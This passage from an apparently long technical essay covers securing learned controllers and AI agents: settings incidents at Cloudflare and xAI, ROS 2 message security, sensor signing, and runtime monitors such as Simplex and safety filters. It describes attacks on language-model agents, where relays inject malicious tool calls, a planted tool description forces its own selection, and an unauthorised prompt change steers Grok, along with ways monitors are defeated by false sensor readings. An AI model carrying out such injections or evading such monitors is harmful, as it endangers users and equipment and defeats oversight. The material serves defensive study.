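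A second outage followed on 5 December, again without an attacker. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually increasing the amount of data that a security filter could inspect. An internal testing tool could not handle the increase, so they turned it off. This change looked harmless, but it used a separate setting that went to every server within seconds, and it triggered a programming error that had been there for years. The resulting outage affected about 28 per cent of the web traffic that Cloudflare handled and lasted 25 minutes.

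### Changed instructions at xAI

Two incidents at xAI involved written instructions instead of numbers. The company's chatbot, Grok, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process.

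In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software that supplied the bot's instructions, and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The company said that for about 16 hours the update had restored old instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about causing offence, and that Grok had repeated extremist views from users' posts.

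An instruction to match someone's tone is harmless when the other person is polite. The result depended on the combination of instructions and users' posts, just as the drone's result depended on the combination of its two settings.

xAI had an interest in clearing its model, and outsiders could not repeat the exact conditions. Even if the update was the only thing that changed, the model still mattered, because another model might have resisted the same instructions. Fogel and colleagues' chat-template tests found large differences of this kind between models. The claim of independence is therefore reasonable as an account of what changed, but not of everything that contributed to the posts.

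The May incident is closer to a deliberate attack than the July one, which xAI described as a mistake. It shows that a person with internal access could get past a review and change a public chatbot's behaviour for all its users at once, but not that an outsider could. People noticed both incidents quickly because Grok's replies were public and bizarre. A small change to a cooling system's instructions would not have such conspicuous effects. Grok also controlled no machinery.

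### Checking and approving settings

A typed schema is a machine-readable description of every setting, with its type, unit and permitted range. A program compares each new settings file with the schema and rejects anything that does not fit. Joint rules can then cover combinations. For the hall, part of the schema might look like this:

| Setting | Unit and range | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probe offset | Degrees, −1 to 1 | The corrected reading agrees with a neighbouring probe |
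| Upper scaling bound | Degrees, 30 to 80 | Equal to the bound used to train the loaded network |
| Maximum fan speed | Per cent, 80 to 100 | High enough to cool the servers now installed |
| Overheating alarm | Degrees, 25 to 31 | Lower than the current cut-out threshold |

The offset of −3 degrees and the fan cap of 50 per cent both fail the range check. A scaling bound of 60°C passes the range check but fails the joint rule if the old network is still loaded. An attacker could still choose an offset of −1 if the neighbouring probe had the same offset, and the air would then settle at 28°C instead of 27. The schema limits the damage in that case but does not prevent the attack. Anyone who can edit the schema's ranges can make a bad value acceptable, so the schema also needs protection, and some limits should not be remotely editable.

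Operators can sign settings files as they sign models, and keep a version history. But a system that generates a new file every few minutes has to sign each one automatically. Cloudflare's bad feature file came from the legitimate system, so it would have had a valid signature. Signing protects against someone swapping or editing a file later, but operators still need the schema to catch bad files from a trusted source.

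Under two-person approval, one person proposes a change and another must accept it. xAI already had a review process in May 2025, but the change to Grok's prompt bypassed it. Such a rule works better if the software that loads the prompt rejects any change without both signatures. After the incident, xAI said it would add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, publish Grok's prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a strange instruction only if the bot is using the published version.

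A second reviewer is less useful against accidents like the one at Cloudflare in December, because the reviewer could just as easily think that turning off a testing tool is harmless. Approval also takes time, and a technician who has to replace a probe at night needs a quick way to enter its calibration, perhaps with a temporary approval that expires the next morning.

### Staged release and the last good settings

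In a staged release, the operator applies a change to a small part of the system, watches what happens, and continues only if nothing goes wrong, so nobody has to recognise a bad setting in advance. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (May 2026) announced that the company had finished making its network safer in this way.

Cloudflare built Snapstone, a system that packages configuration changes and releases them gradually. It monitors the network at each step and automatically reverses the change if there is trouble. If a server receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, the affected service either carries on with reduced functions or stops, depending on what engineers chose for that service in advance. In that situation, the bot detection service lets traffic through.

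Cloudflare also introduced written rules for its programmers, and AI reviewers check all code against them. One rule requires a service to confirm that the data it depends on is in the expected state before using it. The company expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The prediction is sensible, but it comes from the company that built the system, and nobody can rerun the outage to test it.

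An incident on 20 February 2026, before the work was complete, is some independent evidence that gradual changes help. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a faulty change that withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, a quarter of those Cloudflare was announcing for them. Because the change was reaching customers in steps, engineers could reverse it before it affected everyone.

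Reversing the change did not restore what it had already removed. The incident lasted just over six hours, and restoring the settings took most of that time. Engineers had to restore about 300 of the address blocks by hand because a software fault had deleted the blocks' configuration. An operator therefore needs a separate copy of the old settings as well as a way to stop a bad release.

A staged release in the hall could begin with one cooling unit, much as Zhan and colleagues' policy began with only some of a room's units. The trial has to last long enough for the air to warm up, which takes much longer than for an error page to appear.

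The trial also needs a measurement that the new setting cannot affect. An automatic health check that relied on the altered probe would approve the −3 degree offset and send it to the rest of the hall.

The last good settings can also go out of date. If a technician replaces a probe and the new calibration file is faulty, the old file describes a probe that is no longer there. The server should then ignore that probe and use the neighbouring probes, or hand control to the conventional system. An attacker could also exploit the fallback by corrupting each new file so that the hall keeps its old settings. This has the same effect as a freeze attack on software updates, so repeated rejections should trigger an alert to staff even when the hall appears to be running normally.

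## Middleware, and the difference between an authentic message and a true one

A correctly calibrated probe and a correctly configured policy still depend on the middleware that carries messages between them. Someone who can send, delay or block those messages can slow the hall's fans without editing a file.

### Publish-subscribe messaging in ROS 2

Much robot software runs on Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), an open-source framework that *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes as the de facto standard. ROS 2 divides a robot's software into nodes, which are programs that each do one job, such as reading a camera or driving a motor. Nodes exchange data through topics, named channels that each carry one type of message. A node publishes a message to a topic without waiting for a reply, and every node subscribed to that topic receives a copy.

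Suppose the server hall's message bus used ROS 2. The probes would publish to a temperature topic. The policy would subscribe to that topic and publish its output to a fan-speed topic, which the fan controllers would subscribe to.

In a ROS 2 service, one node sends a request and another returns a response. Nodes also have parameters, which are settings that other nodes can change through a service while the program is running. If the hall's scaling bounds were parameters, one request could raise the upper bound from 40 to 60°C, with the same effect as editing the settings file.

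ROS 2 leaves the transport of messages to separate software, by default an implementation of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard. In a process called discovery, each node announces its topics, and DDS connects publishers and subscribers whose topic names and message types match. An engineer can therefore add a thermometer without changing the policy's program, but an intruder's program can join just as easily unless the owner has switched on security.

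### What a bad message does to the fans

In the earlier example, the straight-line policy runs the fans at 80 per cent when the air is at 27°C, which holds the temperature steady. A false message of 24°C lowers them to 50 per cent. If the policy uses the latest message on the topic, the attacker doesn't have to block the real probe's messages. With ten false readings for every genuine one, the policy would act on a false one about ten times in eleven.

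A late message can do harm even though its content is correct. Suppose that running the fans ten percentage points above 80 cools the air by 1 degree before the next reading, and running them ten points below warms it by 1 degree. If the air rises to 28°C, the policy sets the fans to 90 per cent and the air is back at 27°C by the next reading. The result is different if every reading arrives one step late:

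| Step | True temperature | Reading the policy receives | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28°C | 27°C | 80% |
| 2 | 28°C | 28°C | 90% |
| 3 | 27°C | 28°C | 90% |
| 4 | 26°C | 27°C | 80% |
| 5 | 26°C | 26°C | 70% |
| 6 | 27°C | 26°C | 70% |
| 7 | 28°C | 27°C | 80% |

Step 7 is the same as step 1, so the temperature repeats the same cycle and never settles. If the readings are two steps late, the swings grow until the fans reach their limits. A walking robot can tolerate much less delay than a server hall. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, says that a 50-millisecond delay can make a four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs and fall.

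Repeating an old message is worse than shifting the calibration. With the offset of −3 degrees, the reading still rose with the air, and the room settled at 30°C. A genuine reading of 24°C from last night, sent repeatedly, does not rise, so the fans stay at 50 per cent and the air warms until the cut-out takes over at 32°C.

A missing message often has the same effect, because many programs keep using the last value they received. DDS has a reliability setting that enforces delivery, but Lee and colleagues note that its deadline setting only signals that a message is overdue, so the programmer still has to decide what the fans should do when that happens.

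### Five properties of a message

People often call a message secure or authentic when they have checked only some of the five properties in the table below. SROS 2, the set of tools that configures DDS's security features for ROS 2, covers some of these properties much better than others.

| Property | What it would rule out in the hall | What SROS 2 provides |
|---|---|---|
| The sender is known | A stranger's laptop posing as a probe | A certificate for each participant, signed by an authority that the owner usually runs |
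| The sender is permitted | The lighting system publishing temperatures | A signed permission file that lists the topics each participant may use |
| The content is intact | Someone changing 27 to 24 on the way | Cryptographic protection of each message |
| The content is fresh | Last night's reading arriving this afternoon | Partial protection, depending on the configuration |
| The content is true | A probe that reads 3 degrees too low | Nothing |

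Sabouri warns that a partly configured system can remain open to replayed messages. If messages are numbered, the recipient can detect a repeat because it has already received that number. But if someone holds back every message for ten minutes, the messages still arrive in order, so their numbers don't reveal the delay. To detect that, the recipient needs a timestamp and a clock it can trust, or it can send a random number that the reply has to include, as in attestation.

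The permission file controls which topics a device can publish to, not the values it publishes. The owner can use the file to let a probe publish temperatures, but not to ensure that those temperatures are correct.

### Weaknesses in SROS 2's permissions

Permissions were also less secure than they looked. Deng, Xu and colleagues examined three ROS 2 releases in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022). They assumed that the owner had configured SROS 2 correctly but that an attacker controlled one robot in the fleet. They picked out 23 functions critical for communication from more than 500,000 lines of code and built a formal model of how nodes and DDS use them. They then used a model checker, a program that searches for sequences of events that break a rule, to test the model against six requirements from the official ROS 2 threat model.

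They found three weaknesses in SROS 2's design and default settings:

- Old permission files stayed valid after the owner issued new ones. A robot could keep its former access with a file whose signature was still correct, much as a rollback attack uses an old signed release.
- New permissions took effect only when a node restarted, so a compromised robot could keep its access by not restarting.
- By default, SROS 2 signed certain messages without encrypting them. A compromised robot could work out which nodes used which topics and infer what the other robots were doing.

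A fourth problem was that many permission files in official sample projects also listed other nodes' access. Owners who copied these files would reveal the same information.

In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept access to areas it had finished cleaning and closed automatic doors in front of other robots. Deng and colleagues also tested three real wheeled robots in a warehouse scenario. False position reports led the central planner to send one of them into walls and other robots. When the researchers switched on that robot's own obstacle avoidance, it stopped moving because the planner's commands conflicted with what the robot detected around it. The robots took their routes from a task planner, so these tests did not involve a learned policy.

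An owner would have struggled to find the culprit afterwards, because the messages did not identify their publisher and SROS 2 kept no log.

The ROS 2 maintainers acknowledged the findings and added instructions to the testing version for revoking old certificates by hand. No complete, automated fix existed when the paper came out. Deng and colleagues proposed their own, which encrypts each message for its permitted recipients and lets them verify the sender. It stopped all three attacks when they repeated the physical tests, though they say it cannot stop a robot from flooding the others with messages. It also cannot help if a robot reports a false position for itself, since the robot is allowed to send that information.

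### Use and cost of SROS 2

The tools only help if owners switch them on. *SROS2* (2022), the paper that presents them, reports that only 26 per cent of survey respondents said their organisations had invested in security. Sabouri's 2026 survey distinguishes robots whose software supports SROS 2 from robots that use it, and describes certificates as a burden. Someone has to issue, renew and revoke them for every participant, which is a lot of work for a large fleet with many programs on each robot.

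DDS security also adds delay. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured the delay with security on and off. The difference was largest for small messages, because encryption and integrity checks add a fixed amount of time to each one. For larger messages, transmission took up most of the time and the difference shrank. This is a drawback for control systems, because temperatures, joint angles and motor commands are all small.

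*A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) cites measurements in which ROS 2 added up to 50 per cent to the delay of DDS alone for 128-byte messages. Earlier work reviewed in *Design and Benchmarking of the Data Distribution Service* (2026) found that security slowed both running systems and discovery. Its review also mentions a version of DDS security that ties authentication to attestation.

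None of this matters for the hall, where the policy acts every five minutes. But a four-legged robot corrects its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, according to Sabouri, so each cycle lasts only 1 to 10 milliseconds and even a small delay could use up much of it. One way to avoid this is to run the balance loop on a single computer and protect the slower topics that cross the network, but the balance loop then depends on that computer's security.

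### A robot interface that did not check its caller

SROS 2 protects only the traffic that passes through it, and an attacker may have other ways into a robot. In May 2026, the Danish company Universal Robots disclosed a critical flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs its collaborative arms. These arms are conventional automation, and the flaw did not involve a learned model.

Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw in the Dashboard Server, a network interface to the robot arm's controller. An attacker who could reach this interface could run commands on the controller's operating system without authenticating. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

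The interface did not establish who was calling or whether the caller had permission, which are the first two of the five properties. It also did not separate a caller's input from operating system commands. Even if a learned policy sent authenticated targets to such an arm through ROS 2, an intruder could still take over the controller through the Dashboard Server.

The attack was possible only if the owner had enabled the interface and the attacker could reach it over the network. Universal Robots says that its arms are not meant to be directly accessible from the internet and that company firewalls typically prevent this. But Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, said in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that factory networks often have no internal barriers, so an attacker may get a first foothold without much difficulty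 and could go on to compromise a whole fleet. Both statements can be true, because a firewall at the edge of the factory doesn't block attacks from a compromised laptop inside it.

Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw. Universal Robots advises owners who cannot update immediately to disable the interface if they don't use it, or to accept connections only from trusted machines. The second option is weaker than authentication, because an intruder on a trusted machine would still be able to connect.

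CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), issued three days after the company's advisory, lists the product as deployed worldwide in critical manufacturing. The vulnerability tracker OffSeq had no evidence of exploitation as of 30 October 2026.

### Signing measurements at the sensor

DDS security protects a message only after a program has handed it to DDS. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) pointed out in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* that it assumes the operating system is secure and does not keep checking. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a physical robot arm with SROS 2 switched on. They altered messages before the software signed them, and the system delivered the altered messages as authentic.

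Shen and colleagues propose signing earlier. A trusted component at the sensor, such as a secure microcontroller, would sign each measurement together with a counter as it took the measurement. The software between the sensor and the policy could still withhold a reading, but it could not change the reading or reuse an old one without failing the recipient's checks.

Noori and Shepherd (2026), in *SensorGuard-RV*, built something close to this for an accelerometer, using a reprogrammable chip. It protects readings on their way from the sensor to a processor in the same device:

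1. When the device starts, trusted firmware configures the sensor and then hands it over to a dedicated circuit. Only a reset can undo the handover, so no other software can reconfigure the sensor or read it directly in the meantime.
2. The circuit takes each reading, encrypts it and adds an authentication tag, using a key that software cannot access.
3. Ordinary software copies the resulting packet through memory, without having to be trustworthy.
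4. A special processor instruction checks the tag and the packet's sequence number. It releases the reading only if the tag is valid and the number is higher than the last one.

The circuit and the processor also share a value that changes at each start, so the processor rejects packets from before a reset.

The protection added little delay. A reading reached the processor in about 52 microseconds, and the system handled 19,015 readings a second, 5 per cent more than with an ordinary software driver, because the processor no longer had to fetch each byte itself. However, a 4-byte measurement became a 24-byte packet, and estimated power consumption rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts. The extra power is trivial in a data centre but could matter a great deal in a battery-powered sensor.

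The hall would need more than this design offers, because its readings have to cross a network. Each probe would need its own key, and the policy's server would need a way to verify the readings and to replace the key of a faulty probe. A different kind of sensor would also need changes to the circuit.

Even then, a valid signature would leave several questions open, starting with how old the reading is. Noori and Shepherd state that their sequence numbers establish the order of the readings but not their age. An attacker who delayed every packet by one step would produce the endless swings in the table above, and every tag would still be valid.

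The sensor itself may also be wrong. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malicious firmware in laser-ranging sensors, notes that code signing typically covers a sensor's main firmware but not its calibration tables. If a probe in the hall has an offset of −3°C, it will sign a reading of 24°C when the air is at 27°C, and the signature will be valid.

Finally, no signature can show that the probe is measuring the right thing. Noori and Shepherd say their design does not protect against physical manipulation of the measured quantity. If someone directs cold air at the probe, the reading still arrives intact and fresh from a known and permitted sender, but it is not a useful measure of the room's temperature. An accident can have the same effect, for example if a technician moves a rack and leaves its probe in front of a cooling unit.

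Signing readings at the sensor is still worthwhile where many programs handle them on the way to the policy, because those programs then don't have to be trustworthy. But evidence that a reading is true has to come from a second source, such as the independent sensors that Feng and colleagues recommend comparing.

### Relays between agents and language models

Language-model agents have middleware too. Many send their requests through a relay, also called a router or gateway, which forwards each request to one of several model providers. Most of these agents operate software rather than machinery, but their tool calls (structured requests to run a command or install a package, for example) have effects outside the model.

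A relay decrypts each request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. Even if both connections are secure, the relay can read and change everything that passes between them. The agent can verify that an answer came from the relay, but not that the model generated it.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for relays that abused this position. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), they measured 428 relays. Nine inserted malicious tool calls, and 18 misused credentials that passed through them.

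*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test later in the year of 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. It confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses about code and software setup. This is consistent with the earlier result, because if 9 in 428 relays inject tool calls, a random sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also chose services with public prices and ordinary card or PayPal payment. They sent harmless, self-contained requests, so they would have missed a relay that attacks only long sessions with real credentials.

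The researchers did find a less dramatic problem in four relays, which returned tool calls although the request had forbidden them. Of the 30 calls, 24 came from one relay, and all 30 named a placeholder tool that did nothing. The researchers did not run any of the calls, and they saw none when they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. They could not tell whether the relays had added the calls or a model further along the chain had ignored the setting that forbade them.

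Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The difference may be due to accounting, or the relays may have been adding their own instructions, which would change the model's input in the same way as an altered chat template.

Wu and colleagues recommend that the agent's own software enforce tool permissions by rejecting forbidden calls and inspecting the rest before running them. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) similarly concludes that when a program selects which tools to offer a model, its choice should never count as authorisation. In the paper's small pilot, a language model acted as the selector, and the catalogue contained one planted malicious tool. The selector offered that tool in all 39 tasks when the tool's description contained a demand that it always be chosen, but never with two milder descriptions.

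Checks in the agent's software work well against calls to a forbidden tool but less well against calls to a permitted tool with altered details, such as an installation command that names a malicious package. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, therefore put the part of the relay that handles messages inside an enclave, a region of the processor that the machine's operator cannot read or change. The agent's software checks the enclave's attestation before sending anything. This design blocked all four types of attack in their tests, all of which had succeeded against an ordinary relay, and added about 6 milliseconds to a request.

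As with any attestation, someone still has to read the approved code to know that it is harmless, so Xie and colleagues kept it to 851 lines. When they planted ten faults, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. Their design also assumes an honest provider and model, so if the model writes a harmful tool call, the relay will deliver it unchanged.

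## Operating limits and monitors outside the model

A message bus that works perfectly will still deliver a harmful command from a compromised policy. Operating limits can stop that command because they apply to what the equipment is about to do, regardless of who sent the command or whether its signature is valid.

### States, actions and enforcement

An operating envelope consists of a set of permitted states, a set of permitted actions and a mechanism that enforces both. In the server hall, the limit check restricts fan speeds to between 30 and 100 per cent, and the cut-out enforces the maximum permitted air temperature of 32°C.

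Actions are easier to limit than their effects. A few lines of code can keep every speed command between 30 and 100 per cent, but they can't guarantee that the temperature stays within limits, because a permitted speed of 50 per cent will overheat the hall if it continues. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the same distinction in describing learned cooling in two commercial buildings, where the controller could guarantee limits on its own actions but could only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within their limits.

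Enforcing a temperature limit therefore requires a forecast. Suppose, as in the earlier example of late messages, that fans at 80 per cent hold the air steady and every ten points below that warm it by 1 degree before the next reading:

*T*ₙ₊₁ = *T*ₙ + (80 − *u*ₙ) / 10

A system can be within its limits but unable to stay there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't avoid it. They use "constraint set" for the states that satisfy the limits now, and "safe set" for the subset from which the system can keep satisfying them.

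If the hall's fans need a full interval between readings to change speed, the hall has a safe set too. With the air at 31°C and the fans at 50 per cent, the air will reach 34°C whatever command the fans receive. At that fan speed, the hall is safe only up to 29°C. If a cut-out acts at 32°C, the air could reach 35°C before the fans respond, so the cut-out's threshold has to be well below the temperature that damages the servers. The examples below ignore this delay.

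### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance is the use of a simple, verified mechanism to check a complex controller's actions and override unsafe ones. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller, a simple verified controller and a switch between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe for a known safe set, each cycle has four steps:

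1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor forecasts the state that would follow.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the switch lets the action through.
4. If not, the switch uses the simple controller's action instead.

Engineers prove beforehand that the simple controller keeps the system inside the safe set once it is there. A system that starts in the set stays there, because each action either passes the forecast check or comes from the simple controller. The proof doesn't depend on the complex controller, so it holds even if that controller is a neural network nobody understands, or if an attacker has replaced it.

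Simplex dates from the 1990s and is still a standard proposal for learned controllers. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes that only the switch and the simple controller need certification in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on Simplex because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

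Even the simple controller doesn't always need a proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the proof with checks during operation. Such a system accepts a new action only if it has found a safe escape route from the state that follows. Otherwise, it follows the last safe route it found. Mehmood and colleagues used this method to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

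The designers must also decide when the complex controller gets control back. Suppose the hall is running the older policy from the earlier example, and the cut-out runs the fans at full speed for one interval, cooling the air from 32 to 30°C. If the cut-out then hands control back, the older policy slows the fans and the air passes 32°C again within two readings. A latched cut-out avoids this cycle by keeping control until some other condition is met, such as a technician's inspection.

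Fighter aircraft use the same idea with a human pilot as the complex controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called "recover" three times over the radio. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

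### Safety filters

A Simplex switch is abrupt because one controller or the other has full control. A safety filter instead changes the proposed action as little as possible. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes a filter for data centre cooling that replaces any unsafe action the policy chooses with the nearest safe one. The paper also proposes testing each candidate policy in a detailed simulation of the facility before deployment.

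One common way to decide which actions are safe is a control barrier function, *h*, which measures the remaining margin before a limit. The condition is that each step may use up no more than a fixed share, γ, of the current margin:

*h*(*x*ₙ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(*x*ₙ), with γ between 0 and 1

If the margin starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so the system never crosses the limit.

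Suppose the hall's filter has a limit of 30°C, a little below the cut-out's threshold, and γ is 0.5. The margin is *h* = 30 − *T*. Putting the forecast into the condition gives a minimum fan speed:

*u* ≥ 80 − 5 × (30 − *T*)

| Air temperature | Minimum from the filter | Approved policy | Older policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22°C | 40% | 30%, raised to 40% | 30%, raised to 40% |
| 27°C | 65% | 80% | 50%, raised to 65% |
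| 29°C | 75% | 100% | 58%, raised to 75% |
| 30°C | 80% | 100% | 62%, raised to 80% |

Under the older policy, the air now warms from 27 to 28.5, then 29.25, then about 29.6°C. It approaches 30°C but never passes it, so the cut-out never triggers. The approved policy runs unchanged at these temperatures.

In the first row, the filter's caution makes it speed up the fans at 22°C, although slower fans would only have warmed the air to 27°C. Raising γ to 0.7 would prevent this intervention but let the air temperature approach the limit faster.

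### An argument for tolerating compromise

According to Hobbs and colleagues, a verified mechanism of this kind keeps the whole system safe regardless of the primary controller. This suggests a reassuring argument about attacks on the layers around a model. An intruder may swap the policy, edit its settings or forge its messages, but the outer limit will still prevent serious harm. The argument has four premises:

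1. The limits are right, so every state they permit is harmless.
2. The device that enforces them receives true measurements.
3. That device is separate, so an attacker who controls the policy cannot alter it.
4. The fallback is safe and still works.

The conclusion follows if all four are true. But the equipment alone doesn't guarantee any of them, and an attacker needs only one to be false.

The premise about limits can fail without an attack. The filter's formula assumes that 80 per cent fan speed holds the air steady. If the operator adds servers and the hall needs 90 per cent, the filter will let the air warm past 30°C while its calculations show a safe margin. The building experiments in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* included a pessimistic margin in their forecasts for this reason, but this works only if the margin is large enough.

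A remotely adjustable limit is weaker still, because anyone allowed to change it can remove its protection. The PX4 drone autopilot normally limits a drone's pitch rate to 220 degrees per second. Amorim and colleagues cite a crash at 221, with two other settings high, yet the autopilot accepts remote commands that raise the limit to 1,800.

An attacker can still cause harm within correct limits. With the calibration offset of −3 degrees, the hall settles at 30°C, which its envelope permits indefinitely. That temperature may be harmless to the servers for a day but may shorten their service life if it lasts a year.

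### A cut-out with its own probe

The easiest way to test the premise about measurements is to compare two versions of the cut-out. One has its own probe and wiring, and the other saves money by using the reading that the policy receives.

| What has gone wrong | Cut-out with its own probe | Cut-out that shares the policy's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Older policy, true readings | Acts at 32°C | Acts at 32°C |
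| Offset of −3 degrees | Does not act; the air settles at 30°C | Does not act; the air settles at 30°C |
| Offset of −8 degrees | Acts at 32°C | Never acts; the air settles at 35°C |
| An old reading of 24°C, repeated | Acts at 32°C | Never acts; the air keeps warming |

The two versions work equally well against a bad policy, so a test that used only bad policies would show no benefit from the second probe. They differ when the reading is false, because with only one probe, both the policy and the device meant to restrain it rely on that false reading.

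The safety filter has the same weakness. With the air at 27°C and the offset of −3 degrees, the policy and the filter both receive 24°C. The policy commands 50 per cent, and the filter allows this command because its calculated minimum is also 50 per cent. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) states formally that the barrier guarantee requires the condition to hold for the true state, which a sensor attack can hide.

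*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on a drone with a conventional controller. The drone flew laps inside a square, and an ordinary safety filter was supposed to keep it there. The researchers falsified one position measurement on its way to the control software. In simulation, the drone left the square when they fixed the measurement at a constant value or scaled it down. A real drone also left the square when they added a constant error of a quarter of the square's width. Random noise did not drive the drone out in either setting.

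The improved filter uses redundant measurements to work out every position the drone could be in if any one measurement were false, and it allows only actions that satisfy the barrier condition for all of those positions. The filter brought the drone back inside the square and kept it there. In the hall, a filter with probes reading 24 and 27°C would have to act as though the air were at 27°C.

This protection covers only one false measurement out of eight. In the flight tests, the second set of readings was copied from the first, so the tests give little evidence of how well two independent sensors would agree. Sometimes no action is safe for every position the drone could be in. In that case the drone stopped and hovered, which an aeroplane cannot do.

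### TRITON and the assumption of separation

Engineers have long known that the enforcing device should be separate from the controller it limits. *S3A* (2012) describes a form of Simplex that puts the simple controller and the switch on a dedicated chip, separate from the complex controller's processor, and uses this design to protect against malware. Amorim and colleagues isolated their drone's monitor in software for the same reason. If the hall's cut-out were a program on the policy's server, anyone who rewrote that server's firmware could switch it off.

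Industrial plants go further and install a safety instrumented system, a set of computers used only to shut the plant down safely in an emergency. In 2017 attackers reprogrammed one at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East that used Triconex safety controllers from Schneider Electric. These controllers were conventional automation, with no learned model.

According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the plant's business network to its control network and then to the safety system. They installed malware there, now known as TRITON, that altered the safety controllers' firmware in memory and gave the attackers complete remote control. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

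The TRITON attack failed because bugs in the attackers' malware caused an anomaly that several of the safety controllers detected, and the plant shut itself down. Investigators found the malware while looking into the shutdown. The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* notes that such systems have triple redundancy in case one part fails. This protects against random faults, which rarely affect three parts at once, but does much less against an attacker who can change the software on all of them.

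TRITON on its own would not have caused an explosion. According to a US analysis quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, safety systems do not directly control the process, so a process that is working correctly carries on. The danger comes from combining an attack on the safety system with one on the process. In the hall, disabling the cut-out has no visible effect, and repeating an old reading has none until the air gets hot. Someone who does both can overheat the servers with nothing to stop it.

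The plant had a dedicated safety system, but the attackers could still reach it over the network. The FBI now recommends isolated networks for safety systems, one-way gateways for programs that need their data, locked cabinets, and an alarm whenever the physical key on a controller is in the position that allows reprogramming. The key is a particularly good defence for the hall's cut-out because nobody can turn it remotely, but it works only if staff turn it back after maintenance.

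### Whether the fallback still works

Full fan speed is a good fallback in the hall as long as the fans respond to commands. If altered firmware slows them too much, as in the earlier example, the cut-out has to shut the servers down. It can do this reliably only if it disconnects the power through its own wiring rather than by sending a request to the compromised software.

Other machines have no obvious safe state. An aeroplane in flight can't brake to a stop as a car usually can, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest fallbacks such as flying in a circle known to be clear.

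A fallback can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. If Auto GCAS relied on a failed navigation system, it could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore doesn't act when it detects a failure in a system it depends on. This is sensible protection against accidents, but an attacker might be able to disable Auto GCAS by faking such a failure, without tampering with Auto GCAS itself.

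### Limits that stop equipment needlessly

An attacker who wants to stop a service without destroying anything can use the operating limits to do it. Lowering the cut-out's threshold from 32 to 26°C will make it trip during normal operation and run the fans at full speed, which takes almost twice as much power as running them at 80 per cent. If the attacker heats the cut-out's probe instead, the reading will stay high however fast the fans turn, and the cut-out will shut down a hall of healthy servers. The more independent the cut-out is, the harder it is for the rest of the system to overrule it.

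TRITON also caused a needless shutdown, apparently by accident. At a petrochemical plant, a shutdown is far better than an explosion, but shutting down a hospital's servers could itself be dangerous. Giving each threshold a minimum as well as a maximum limits this kind of misuse. A second independent probe also helps, if the cut-out warns staff of any disagreement between the probes before it disconnects the power. But waiting for two probes to agree makes the cut-out slower and lets an attacker block it by falsifying either one.

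People also switch off equipment that keeps interrupting them needlessly. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to set the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

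### Comparing measurements with a forecast

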